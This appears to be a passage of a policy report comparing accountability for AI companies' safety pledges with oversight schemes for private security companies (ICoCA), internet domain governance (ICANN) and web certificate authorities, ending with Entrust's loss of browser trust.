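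In its July 2025 framework, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Meta replaced that framework in April 2026. Under the new one, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the model. They could still decide to stop development, but Meta no longer promises in advance that they will.

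OpenAI has weakened its commitment to halt development but has not voided it. Its first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. The second, from April 2025, still provides for a halt at the critical level, and METR counted it among the policies with conditions for halting development. But OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other developers' models, provided that it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its own protections remain stronger than the other developers'.

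Google DeepMind is the hardest to judge. Its May 2024 framework provided for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, but it let the company take other precautions instead. The index's reviewers think later versions have effectively voided this provision, but METR listed the September 2025 version among the frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment. The current version, from April 2026, still says that Google will release a model outside the company only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. It does not make clear which body that is, or whether that body could stop a release that Google's executives wanted.

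All four companies' policies still describe some kind of safety decision before release, and none reserves a right to release a model the company has found to be unsafe. Russell, commenting on the index, went further than the policies do when he said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". But each company has kept more discretion over what counts as unsafe, so outsiders will find it harder to object.

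Anthropic has given the fullest explanation. Besides pointing to its competitors, it said that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available before such trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and uncertain evidence was unlikely to do that.

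Anthropic also blamed politics, citing the lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost (*Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, as the scientific explanation holds, that is a reason to distrust the threshold but hardly a reason to feel safer about the model. The competitive explanation is stronger, but each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others another example they can cite to justify doing the same. One of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

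OpenAI would at least have to announce publicly any use of its exception. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them.

In 2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

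### Google's late safety report

Wang and colleagues gave Google its point for publishing safety evaluations up to the end of 2024. Google then became the subject of the best-known dispute over whether a company had broken a pledge. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Within days Google had made the model available to everyone who used the free Gemini app.

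Google had agreed at the White House to publish reports on major new models, including "the safety evaluations conducted". It had also signed up to the Seoul promises on transparency, including the one about outside involvement. Neither commitment set a deadline for publishing this information after a model's release.

Journalists were the first to question Google about the missing model card. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Fortune then reported that Google appeared to have broken its promises by not publishing one. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card did not mention the company's own Frontier Safety Framework, and several AI policy experts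 told reporters that it had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its promises. Google published a fuller version on 28 April, which referred to outside testers without naming them.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They argued that calling a model experimental makes no difference once the public can use it. They asked Google to treat public access as deployment, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose who had tested each model and when.

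Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It now named some of the outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute. But it said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it in March, so the institute's work could not have influenced the decision to release it.

The parliamentarians had the better argument about the word "experimental", because hundreds of millions of people could use the model and a flaw would have done the same damage whatever Google called the release. Google's defence was stronger on timing. It had never promised a report on the day of release, and it probably complied with the wording of the Seoul text. But the White House promise covered major public releases, and a report published three weeks after release does little for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

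Nobody ruled on the dispute, and the British government is not known to have acted. The parliamentarians' letter gave them no power to make Google answer. Google did publish a model card and a separate frontier safety report with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. The embarrassment may have helped, but California had also passed a law by then. From January 2026, it would require large developers to publish such information by the time they released a new frontier model.

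### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic did almost the reverse, holding back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

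Smaller-scale research is continuing. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable.

Nine months earlier, the same company had given up its promise to pause, but the training delay shows that it was still willing to slow down for safety. Delays are expensive for a company in a race, so it deserves some credit for this one. However, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

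The old policy tied a pause to a threshold, so an outsider could ask whether a model had crossed it. But Anthropic chose the length of the new delay itself, and it will judge whether the security and alignment work has gone well enough to continue. It also decides where smaller-scale research ends and pretraining begins. METR has seen internal data for its reviews of some of Anthropic's other claims, but it cannot enforce a start date. If Anthropic began early, the public would probably find out only from the company or an employee.

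## How does the private security industry's code hold its members to account?

In 2010, private security companies signed a worldwide voluntary code, but as with the AI pledges, nobody had the job of checking whether they kept it. Three years later, the companies, several governments and a group of human rights organisations founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to do that job. ICoCA can question a company, judge its conduct and expel it. But it is small, has no legal authority over anyone who hasn't joined, and has rarely used its strongest powers.

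### Guards beyond the reach of the courts

After the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States and its allies hired tens of thousands of armed contractors to guard diplomats, convoys and bases. In Iraq, the American-led occupation authority gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi courts for anything they did under their contracts. Afghan courts were too weak to try many cases against foreigners. The contractors' home states could in theory prosecute them, but the witnesses were in a war zone and it was often unclear whether those states' criminal laws applied.

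On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed seventeen Iraqi civilians. Iraq could not try them. An American jury convicted four of the guards seven years later, and President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had already begun talks about contractors, and in September 2008 seventeen states endorsed the result, the Montreux Document. It set out what international law already required of states that hire security companies, states where the companies work and states where they are based. It also added about seventy good practices, but created no new law. Because the document addressed only states, the companies then negotiated a code with governments and human rights groups. The code limits when guards may use force,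 bans torture and sexual exploitation, and requires companies to vet and train their staff and to give people a way to complain.

Fifty-eight companies signed the code in Geneva in November 2010, and more than 700 had signed by 2013. Signing required almost nothing of them, but joining the association meant paying fees and accepting inspection, and far fewer companies joined. ICoCA's *2019-2020 Annual Report* (2020) counted 94 companies taking part, though some of the original signatories had no doubt closed by then.

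The association was also slow to start work. It held its first meeting in September 2013, and ICoCA (2015) announced two years later that members had approved a way of certifying companies. According to a notice from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, members did not adopt the procedures that made the association operational until September 2016. That was almost six years after the companies signed the code. At that pace, the Seoul commitments would not have a working complaints process until 2030.

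### A board that no group controls

ICoCA's *The Articles of Association* divides members into companies, civil society organisations and governments. Each group elects four of the board's twelve directors. A decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group, so three directors from the same group can block it by withholding their votes. To suspend a security company, the board therefore needs the votes of at least two directors elected by security companies.

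The articles are also meant to stop companies from capturing the civil society seats. Civil society members must be non-profit organisations with a record in human rights or related law, and the association judges their independence by their funding and working relationships.

Governments have been harder to recruit. One of their four board seats was vacant in 2020 and still vacant in 2025, so any two of the three remaining government directors, from Switzerland, Britain and the United States, can block a decision. Iraq, where more of the companies operate than anywhere else, is not a member. Member governments originally had to report on how they were carrying out the Montreux Document. According to ICoCA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), members removed that duty in 2023 to make joining easier. Governments therefore help to judge companies without having to report on their own conduct.

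Companies can take part at three levels. Certified members have passed an outside audit, and transitional members have a plan to pass one within two years. Affiliates are not members and cannot vote, but they agree to follow the code and accept monitoring. ICoCA's *Sixth Annual General Assembly Report* (2020) records the vote that created the affiliate category, which was meant to bring in companies that were not ready for certification. At the end of October 2025, fewer than half of the 177 companies were certified (85), while 22 were transitional and 70 were affiliates, according to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025).

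Every member company must complete a yearly self-assessment, which ICoCA's *Company Self-Assessment* describes as a core part of its monitoring. Staff compare the answers with about 550 indicators and tell each company where it falls short. Since 2020 they have also asked for evidence. That year some companies sent documents in Chinese, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the staff could not read. This mattered because the following year's self-assessment showed that member companies had more personnel in China than in any other country, according to ICoCA's *Q2 2022 Board Meeting Minutes* (2023).

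The executive director can also send a team to review a company's work on the ground, unless the board objects. Any member, including a civil society group, may ask for such a review. When staff suspect a violation of the code, they refer it to the board, which can set the company a deadline to correct it. If the company misses the deadline or acts in bad faith, the board "shall initiate suspension proceedings". The board still has discretion despite the word "shall", because it first decides whether the company has anything to correct, and later whether it has made a reasonable effort.

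This is much more than any AI pledge has. The board is a forum in Bovens's full sense. It can act in 106 countries and sea areas without having jurisdiction in any of them, because the companies accepted its authority when they joined. It therefore has no power over a company that never joins or that leaves.

### Who pays the auditor?

A company that wants certification must first hire an outside firm to audit it against one of three recognised standards: the American PSC.1, the international ISO 18788, or ISO 28007, which covers guards on ships. ICoCA reviews the result, along with extra information about human rights, and issues a certificate valid for three years.

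ICoCA (2025) certified that the "systems and policies" of SGA Security, an East African company, fully meet the code's principles. The certificate covers Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda until September 2028. A client reading it learns that SGA has suitable rules on the use of force, but not how often its guards have followed them.

*Certifying Private Security Companies* (2019), an article by Sorcha MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt in the *Business and Human Rights Journal*, argues that audits test a company's management systems more than its conduct, and objects that companies pay their own certifiers. An auditor who fails a client may lose it to a more lenient rival, and villagers who live beside a guarded mine have no say in choosing the auditor.

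Auditing a security company's procedures is still useful, because no auditor can watch every guard on every shift, and a company that trains its staff and records each shooting is probably less dangerous than one that does neither. But such an audit can't establish whether a particular guard beat a particular person. Audits of AI safety frameworks have the same limitation. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for stopping a dangerous release without learning whether anyone would use it.

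ICoCA has changed a good deal since 2019, but none of its annual reports describes a change in who pays. In June 2020 it agreed to accept audits from a wider range of certifiers if they met its own tests of competence. It did so because few certifiers were accredited for these particular standards, and the American accreditation programme had gone inactive for lack of applicants. ICoCA's *2020-2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists four newly accepted certifiers and a record 23 first-time certifications. Accepting more certifiers helped companies in countries that had none, but it also gave companies more auditors to choose from, which could make the commercial pressure worse.

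Other changes deal more directly with conduct. Affiliates must now report on the same subjects as members, including detention, weapons and the use of force. Local civil society groups have run pilot projects to monitor security companies during Nigerian elections and around mines in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. ICoCA's *Revisions to the Code* (December 2021) replaced "signatory companies" with members and affiliates, so the code now refers to companies that are monitored.

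A member company asked ICoCA to accept a Chinese national standard, GB/T 42675, as a route to certification. According to ICoCA's *Q3 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the standard overlaps by 95% with ISO 18788 but replaces references to international law, and to bodies such as ICoCA, with Chinese counterparts. The compliance committee split five to one on the request.

The missing 5% is what makes the standard international. If ICoCA accepts the standard unaltered, an auditor could pass a company without checking whether it follows the law that the code is meant to uphold. If ICoCA refuses, it may lose companies in the country where its members have the most staff. The Paris Call's reliance on national standards could lead to a similar dispute.

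### A complaint under Article 13

Suppose that guards from a member company beat a man near a mine. Under Article 13 of the association's rules, he or his representative can send a complaint to the staff in Geneva. The complaint must allege specific conduct that would breach the code and say that it harmed him. The staff will reject the complaint if it is frivolous or concerns only a contract or employment dispute.

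If they accept the complaint, they don't investigate the beating. They tell the man where he might get a remedy, which may well be through the company's own complaints procedure. They can help him reach it, but they have to stay neutral and can't act for him.

The complainant may reply that the company's procedure is unfair, that he can't access it, or that it can't give him an effective remedy. The staff must then review that claim. Their review still covers only the procedure, and whoever runs the procedure decides whether the guards beat him. The staff can discuss the procedure's faults with him and the company, and report to the board.

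The board can recommend that the company improve its procedure by a certain date, or suggest mediation or a different procedure. It cannot order the company to pay the man's hospital bill, because Article 13 provides that the association "shall not impose a specific award on the parties". Even if the man has not been paid, the board may treat the complaint as dealt with once the company has taken reasonable corrective action, or once both sides have referred the claim to a fair procedure that may provide a remedy.

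If the company refuses to cooperate, the board must act, and may suspend or terminate its membership. That is a real threat to a company that needs membership to win contracts. But neither penalty directly helps the man, and the association has no power over the company once it is no longer a member.

The process is limited for good reasons. An association in Geneva has no power to summon witnesses in Tanzania or enforce a judgment there, and companies might not have joined a body that could award damages against them. The process can also run alongside a court case, so the man doesn't have to choose between them. Separately, the staff can treat his allegation as a possible violation of the code and refer it to the board under the monitoring rules. That could lead to a finding about the beating itself, but the matter would be between the association and the company.

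### Why has ICoCA ended so few memberships?

ICoCA publishes short summaries of complaints and terminations for most years. Until recently, it ended several memberships a year, almost always because members failed to complete paperwork or to cooperate.

| Period | Complaints received | Against member companies | Memberships or affiliations ended | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 11 for not filing a self-assessment |
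| 2020–21 | 6 | 1 | At least 3 | 3 for not filing; apparently 2 for bad faith |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 for not cooperating in good faith; 4 unexplained |
| 2022–23 | 2 | 1 | 0 | None needed |
| 2024–25 | 18 | Up to 9 | 0 | None needed |

The figures are rough. The report for 2019–20 gives seven terminations for not filing in one passage and eleven in the summary. The report for 2022–23 records two new complaints alleging a violation of the code, but gives the same running total of such complaints, four, as ICoCA's *Member monitoring 2022 summary* (2023). In 2024–25 the association accepted nine complaints against security companies and turned away another nine because they concerned other kinds of organisation. It also had seven active "compliance concerns", its term for possible breaches under review.

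These summaries have a column for companies that failed to file and another for companies that acted in bad faith, but none for companies that abused someone. The four unexplained terminations in 2022 might include such a case, or those companies may not have paid their fees, which is also a ground for termination. Even the penalty for not filing was milder than it looks, because the four companies that failed to complete the 2021 self-assessment had all already said they were leaving, according to ICoCA's *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022).

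The companies may behave well. They volunteered for inspection, which the worst operators would avoid, and their self-assessments showed better policies in 2022 than in 2021. If a company fixes a problem when the staff point it out, the board has no reason to expel it, and the system is working as intended.

There is stronger evidence that ICoCA misses a lot. In 2020–21 its 101 member companies worked in 76 countries, and none reported registering a complaint or incident of its own. The same was true in 2022–23, although only about a quarter of the companies had filed their self-assessments by then. It is hard to believe that so many companies, some with armed guards in war zones, had nothing to record. ICoCA's staff evidently doubted it too, because in 2022 they listed "no complaints being received" among the areas where companies needed to improve. They also found that some companies had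 not translated their complaints procedures into local languages.

ICoCA's own procedure was little better known. In 2023 it was still planning to make the process more accessible before advertising it. The larger number of complaints in 2024–25 is therefore probably a good sign, since it is more likely to mean that more people have heard of ICoCA than that guards became more violent.

It also has very little money for investigations. Its budget for 2025 was about 1.9 million Swiss francs. In 2024 it had no more than ten full-time staff on average and spent about 77,000 francs on travel, down from 134,000 the year before. It ran a loss in both years, and the 2024 loss cut its reserves by more than half.

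Reluctance to punish may also play a part. Fees from companies provided 39% of ICoCA's income in 2024, so it has some interest in keeping those companies. But the average company paid only about 4,000 francs a year, so losing one would barely affect ICoCA's income. A better reason to hesitate is that an expelled company can keep working with nobody monitoring it. Minutes from late 2023 (ICoCA, 2024) record a board discussion of how to stay involved in dangerous places where the security business is huge but companies may fall below the required standard. According to the same minutes, the association can expel a company that won't or can't remedy a human rights violation, and "lack of transparency" has been a problem in real cases.

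Weak detection is the most likely of these explanations, but outsiders can't be sure because ICoCA rarely says what became of a complaint. Its latest annual report gives complaint totals in a three-row table, without naming a company or describing an outcome. Complainants often need confidentiality, particularly if they live near armed guards, but ICoCA could still publish anonymous summaries. It has promised to expand its public reporting in 2025–26.

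### The review at North Mara

ICoCA made what it calls its first field-based review in December 2024, at the North Mara gold mine in northern Tanzania, which the Canadian company Barrick operates. That April, several UN special rapporteurs, independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, had sent a letter that alleged human rights violations at the mine and mentioned its private security company, which ICoCA had certified. Such letters ask for a response and are not findings of guilt.

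The team spoke to guards, mine managers, police, civil society groups and representatives of local communities. It "did not find evidence" that the company was violating the code, and found no credible evidence implicating it in human rights abuses. ICoCA concluded that the company's staff and managers behaved as one would expect of a certified member. The annual report adds that relations between the mine and its neighbours seem to be improving, partly because of the professional security company.

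However, the review covered only the private guards and how they fitted into Barrick's wider security arrangements, not the Tanzanian police, who also protect the mine. Residents have sued Barrick in Canada over killings and injuries that they attribute to the police, and the British campaign group RAID has made similar allegations for years. Barrick says that it does not control the police. Even if ICoCA was right about the private company, its review did not examine the most serious accusations.

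ICoCA has no authority over the police because they never signed the code. It stated this limit clearly, but someone who hears only that the industry's watchdog inspected North Mara and found no violation could easily take that as a finding about the mine as a whole.

In its published account, ICoCA says that it consulted civil society groups and local communities, but it does not report what they said. It thanks nobody for evidence against the company and describes no disagreement. ICoCA gave its detailed report and recommendations to the security company and to Barrick. People who believe that guards hurt them therefore cannot check whether the team heard their version of events, or why it found the evidence against the company insufficient.

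Barrick's position was also awkward. It was the security company's client, and ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists it as an observer, which can take part in the association's work but not vote. This probably helped the team get into the mine, since the owner controls access. It does not show that Barrick influenced the finding, but a review that local residents had helped design would have been easier to trust. ICoCA may be able to arrange one, because it has agreed to go back.

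Even so, ICoCA went to look eight months after the UN letter and formed its own view. Nobody was responsible for doing the same in the dispute over Google's late safety report.

### What makes membership worth having

ICoCA's threats work only if companies lose something by leaving. Switzerland has made membership valuable by turning the voluntary code into a legal duty for some companies. Its Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad, in force since September 2015, requires companies that provide such services from Switzerland to sign up to the code. The Act applies to companies based in Switzerland wherever they work, but few of the world's large security companies are based there.

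Customers have had more influence. The US State Department made ICoCA membership a condition of bidding for its main contract to guard diplomats, a multibillion-dollar deal. ICoCA's *Factsheet private security companies* (2020) said that its members were becoming preferred suppliers, and named the UN, FIFA, Maersk and Philip Morris International. ICoCA has helped Philip Morris vet companies that bid for its contracts. At least one insurance scheme has offered lower premiums to clients that hire ICoCA members.

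Iraq provides the best evidence that this pressure works. The number of participating companies headquartered there rose from 12 in June 2022 to 22 in October 2023, and ICoCA linked the growth to a rise in tenders in which clients asked for membership. Companies had little else to gain from joining a Swiss association that charges annual fees and has 550 indicators.

Many clients don't ask whether a security company belongs to the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA). In 2020 ICoCA interviewed seven companies about preventing sexual exploitation, and most complained that their clients' buying practices gave them no reason to adopt a policy on it. Two said that clients ignored their membership when awarding contracts. A company with such clients would lose very little if ICoCA expelled it, and one that competes on price might save money.

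ICoCA had hoped the European Union would change this. A directive adopted in 2024 requires large companies to look for human rights risks among their suppliers, and its annex mentions private security. The EU has since delayed the directive and reduced the number of companies it covers.

American support has also weakened. The United States gave ICoCA about 201,000 francs in 2023 and 108,000 in 2024, and the latest annual report does not list it among the governments that contributed in 2025. The United States remains a member and keeps its seat on the board. An American procurement office could drop its requirement by leaving the clause out of its next tender, whereas the Swiss parliament would have to amend a law to end Switzerland's.

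## How are rules enforced on the internet without a world authority?

ICoCA can threaten only companies whose clients ask for membership. Some organizations that govern parts of the internet have more leverage. A company that sells domain names must be accepted by one nonprofit in California, and a company that certifies the identity of websites must be accepted by a few browser makers. The nonprofit and the browser makers have no legal authority over a company abroad, but they can end its business in that market. A third arrangement, the Global Network Initiative, sends independent assessors into technology companies but has little to threaten them with.

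### ICANN and its community

When someone types a web address ending in .org, their computer looks for the right machine by starting from the root zone, a master list of endings such as .org and .africa and the servers responsible for each. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates that list. Anyone can publish a rival list, but almost no computers would use it.

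For endings such as .com and .org, ICANN signs a contract with a registry, which keeps the record of every name under that ending. ICANN also accredits registrars, the companies that sell names to the public. These contracts bind an Estonian or Chinese company as much as a Californian one. Most country endings, such as .uk and .cn, fall outside this system.

ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department until 1 October 2016. The department seldom interfered, but it could have given the work to someone else. Other governments disliked one country having that power, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. When the contract ended, a new body called the Empowered Community took over as the check on ICANN's board.

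The Empowered Community's five members represent the regional bodies that hand out internet addresses, the businesses and non-profits that make policy for generic domain names, the managers of country domain endings, governments, and individual users. *ICANN Empowered Community*, a guide from the NRO, the organisation of the regional address bodies, lists nine powers, including rejecting budgets and bylaw changes, removing individual directors and recalling the entire board. According to Domain Incite, a trade news site, a decision needs at least three votes in favour and no more than one against, so one member can't block the others.

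The community has seldom used these powers to oppose the board. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* said that, until then, all the community had really done was approve board appointments and rubber-stamp the budget. In June 2026, according to letters published by ICANN, the committee for individual users petitioned to reject a bylaw amendment about reviews of the organisation, but the petition expired eight days later. Directors may still behave better because they know the community could remove them, but nobody has tested how readily five such different groups would agree to do it.

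### The fight over .africa

A person harmed by one of ICANN's decisions can also demand an Independent Review Process, in which arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own articles of incorporation or bylaws. The dispute over .africa went through the whole process and then to court. *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021), a California Court of Appeal decision, gives the fullest plain account of the dispute.

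Sophia Bekele, an Ethiopian-born entrepreneur, had the idea of a .africa internet domain in 2006 and founded DotConnectAfrica to run it. The African Union Commission, the African Union's secretariat, backed Bekele in August 2009. In April 2010 it withdrew its support and invited proposals from anyone. DotConnectAfrica boycotted the selection, which Bekele called a sham, and a South African nonprofit, ZA Central Registry, won as the only applicant.

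Both organisations applied to ICANN in 2012. The rules required the winner to have support from at least 60% of the region's governments. In April 2013 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, which has more than 150 members, advised against DotConnectAfrica's application and gave no reasons. A committee of ICANN's board accepted the advice in June and in August refused to reconsider.

DotConnectAfrica asked for an independent review that October. While the case was pending, ICANN signed a contract with ZA Central Registry. The three arbitrators then ordered ICANN to stop processing any application for .africa until they had ruled.

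The arbitrators also had to decide whether their rulings bound ICANN or were only advice, and they held that the rulings were binding. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015) explains that ICANN had made every applicant give up the right to sue, so an applicant it had wronged would have no remedy if ICANN could also ignore the arbitrators. The panel thought that if ICANN wanted "a remedial scheme with no teeth", it should at least have admitted this to applicants before they spent their money. ICANN's bylaws have provided for binding decisions since 2016.

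At the hearing in May 2015, Heather Dryden, the former chair of the governments' committee, testified that the committee had given no rationale and hadn't needed one. "We leave things unclear so we don't have conflict," she said. The panel ruled unanimously in July that ICANN's board had broken its own rules on fairness. DotConnectAfrica had received no notice and no chance to speak before the governments reached their view, and the board should have investigated before acting on that view.

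The arbitrators told ICANN to keep .africa out of the root zone and to resume the application where it had stopped. They also made ICANN pay the whole cost of the proceedings, about $408,000, although each side paid its own lawyers. ICANN's board complied within a week. *ICANN Accountability Deficits Revealed in .AFRICA Panel Ruling*, from ICANN's constituency for noncommercial users (NCUC), argued that the board had little choice because it was under growing pressure to accept reform.

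DotConnectAfrica still lost. It refused to supply new letters of support, insisting that its old ones were enough, and the evaluators rejected the old letters twice. According to BTW Media, the board cleared the way for ZA Central Registry in March 2016, and .africa entered the root zone in February 2017. DotConnectAfrica could have requested a second review but had sued in Los Angeles instead. The appeal court ruled against it in 2021 because it had won several procedural advantages from the arbitrators by telling them that it could not go to court.

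Bekele complains in *Estoppel Blocks Courts, Not History* that an applicant can win a review and still get no remedy for the core harm. That is true, but the ruling concerned only how ICANN made its decision. By July 2013 all 55 African states apparently supported the other applicant, so a fair hearing would probably have ended the same way.

The arbitrators nevertheless had powers that nobody has over an AI pledge, or over a security company under ICoCA's Article 13. They froze the disputed decision for more than a year, obtained internal documents and heard witnesses under oath. But the process took almost two years and required expensive lawyers. It also covers only ICANN's own conduct, so someone defrauded by a website can't use it against the company that registered the site's name.

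### How ICANN punishes registrars

That person can complain to ICANN's compliance staff, who enforce the contracts with registrars. In 2025, by ICANN's count, they sent ten formal breach notices and terminated eight registrars. They were busier in the following months, based on the sum of ICANN's monthly figures (ICANN, 2026).

| August 2025 to July 2026 | Registrars | Registries |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 23,900 | 3,359 |
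| Complaints closed as out of scope | 19,260 | 3,236 |
| First inquiries or notices sent | 2,103 | 202 |
| Formal breach notices | 23 | 0 |
| Terminations | 18 | 0 |

Most complaints concern matters that the contracts don't cover. Hedlund (2026) reported in *Contractual Compliance Report* that almost 94% of complaints in April 2026 were invalid. Some of these come from people who repeatedly submit many incomplete forms, but others presumably come from people with real grievances that ICANN has no power to address.

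The terminations have mostly been over unpaid fees. These were among the reasons for seven of the ten breach notices in 2025 and six of the eight terminations. Eleven of the eighteen terminations in the table came in April 2026, again mainly over fees, and seven of those eleven notices apparently went to the same person. ICoCA's record is similar. In both cases, this is probably because an unpaid bill is easy to prove, while deciding whether a company dealt properly with a report of fraud takes time and judgement.

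ICANN sometimes acts on registrars' conduct. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026) describes an Estonian registrar, trading as Trustname.com, that repeatedly failed to respond properly to reports of abuse, including phishing (using fake websites or messages to steal passwords). ICANN sent it four breach notices before ending its accreditation from 11 September. In July 2025 ICANN also began auditing the registrars with the highest concentration of reported abuse, so it no longer relies entirely on complaints.

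Customers of a terminated registrar normally keep their domain names. Registrars must deposit copies of their customer records with an outside company, and ICANN can use these to move the names to another registrar. ICANN can therefore terminate a registrar without taking thousands of innocent customers offline, which makes the threat of termination more believable.

### California's attorney general and the sale of .org

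In November 2019 the Internet Society, an American nonprofit, agreed to sell the registry for .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities held many of the roughly ten million .org names, and they feared that the new owner would raise prices or give in to governments that wanted critics offline. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control.

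Charities, engineers and members of Congress campaigned against the sale for months. Domain Incite reported that ICANN refused to release more information about it. The Empowered Community had no vote on the sale because none of its nine powers covers such a decision.

But ICANN is a California nonprofit, and the state's attorney general supervises such organisations to make sure they serve their stated purpose. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he wrote to urge ICANN to reject the sale, and warned that the state would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. ICANN had been close to a decision but postponed it. On 30 April its board refused consent, citing the $360 million of debt the registry would have to carry and the loss of the registry's nonprofit status.

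It is hard to know how much the letter mattered, because the board had good reasons of its own and the campaign had already embarrassed it. But Becerra could have taken ICANN to court over its duties as a nonprofit, which few of the campaigners could have done. The timing also suggests the letter had some effect.

The result protected charities in Nairobi and Jakarta as well as those in Los Angeles. But Becerra, California's attorney general, answered to Californians, not to charities abroad. If he had favoured the sale, a charity in Kenya would have had no equivalent official of its own to turn to.

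### Who vouches for a website?

A browser that connects to a bank's site needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. This evidence is a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to its encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the name. For some types of certificate, they also check the applicant's legal identity.

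Almost any trusted certificate authority can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority can put the users of any website at risk. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used that certificate to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each keep a list of the certificate authorities they trust, known as a root store, and set conditions for being on it. An authority that Chrome has removed can keep issuing certificates, but Chrome users who visit a website that relies on one will see a full-page warning instead of the site.

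After the DigiNotar attack, engineers at Google designed a system of public certificate logs. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs, which anyone can read. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to including the certificate. The entries are linked mathematically, so others can detect the discrepancy if an operator deletes or alters one. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack these timestamps, so an authority must submit its certificates to the logs for those browsers to accept them.

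Because certificate logs are public, Google can search them for certificates in its own name that it never requested, and a researcher can scan millions of certificates for errors without asking permission. But the logs record only what a certificate contains, not how carefully the authority checked the applicant.

Certificate authorities must also report their mistakes on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public tracker, where anybody can question them. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, counted 136 incidents that were open at some point between January and 20 May 2024. Sectigo (2024), a certificate authority, said in a podcast that such incidents are a normal part of the business. Browser makers seldom remove an authority from their trusted lists for a mistake alone, but they watch closely how it responds.

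### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

Entrust was one of the oldest certificate authorities. In March 2024, after an outside alert, it found that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. Under the rules, it had five days to revoke them. Entrust argued that the omission had no effect on security and that revocation would disrupt its customers. It kept issuing certificates with the same fault and proposed changing the rule instead.

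After other participants objected strongly, Entrust agreed to revoke the certificates. But by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of them, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). It had revoked 26% of the 1,176 certificates affected by a separate fault.

Entrust was probably right that the missing link put nobody in danger. But a certificate authority that can't revoke certificates quickly after a harmless mistake is unlikely to manage it after a serious attack, when it would need to act just as fast. Some of Entrust's customers had asked for delays because of holidays or the end of the quarter, and an attack could happen at those times too.

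After similar failures in 2020, Entrust promised in writing that it would not deliberately leave faulty certificates in place again and would plan to revoke them on time. In May 2024, Mozilla (2024) asked it for a full report by 7 June, with measurable targets and an explanation of what had happened to its earlier promises.

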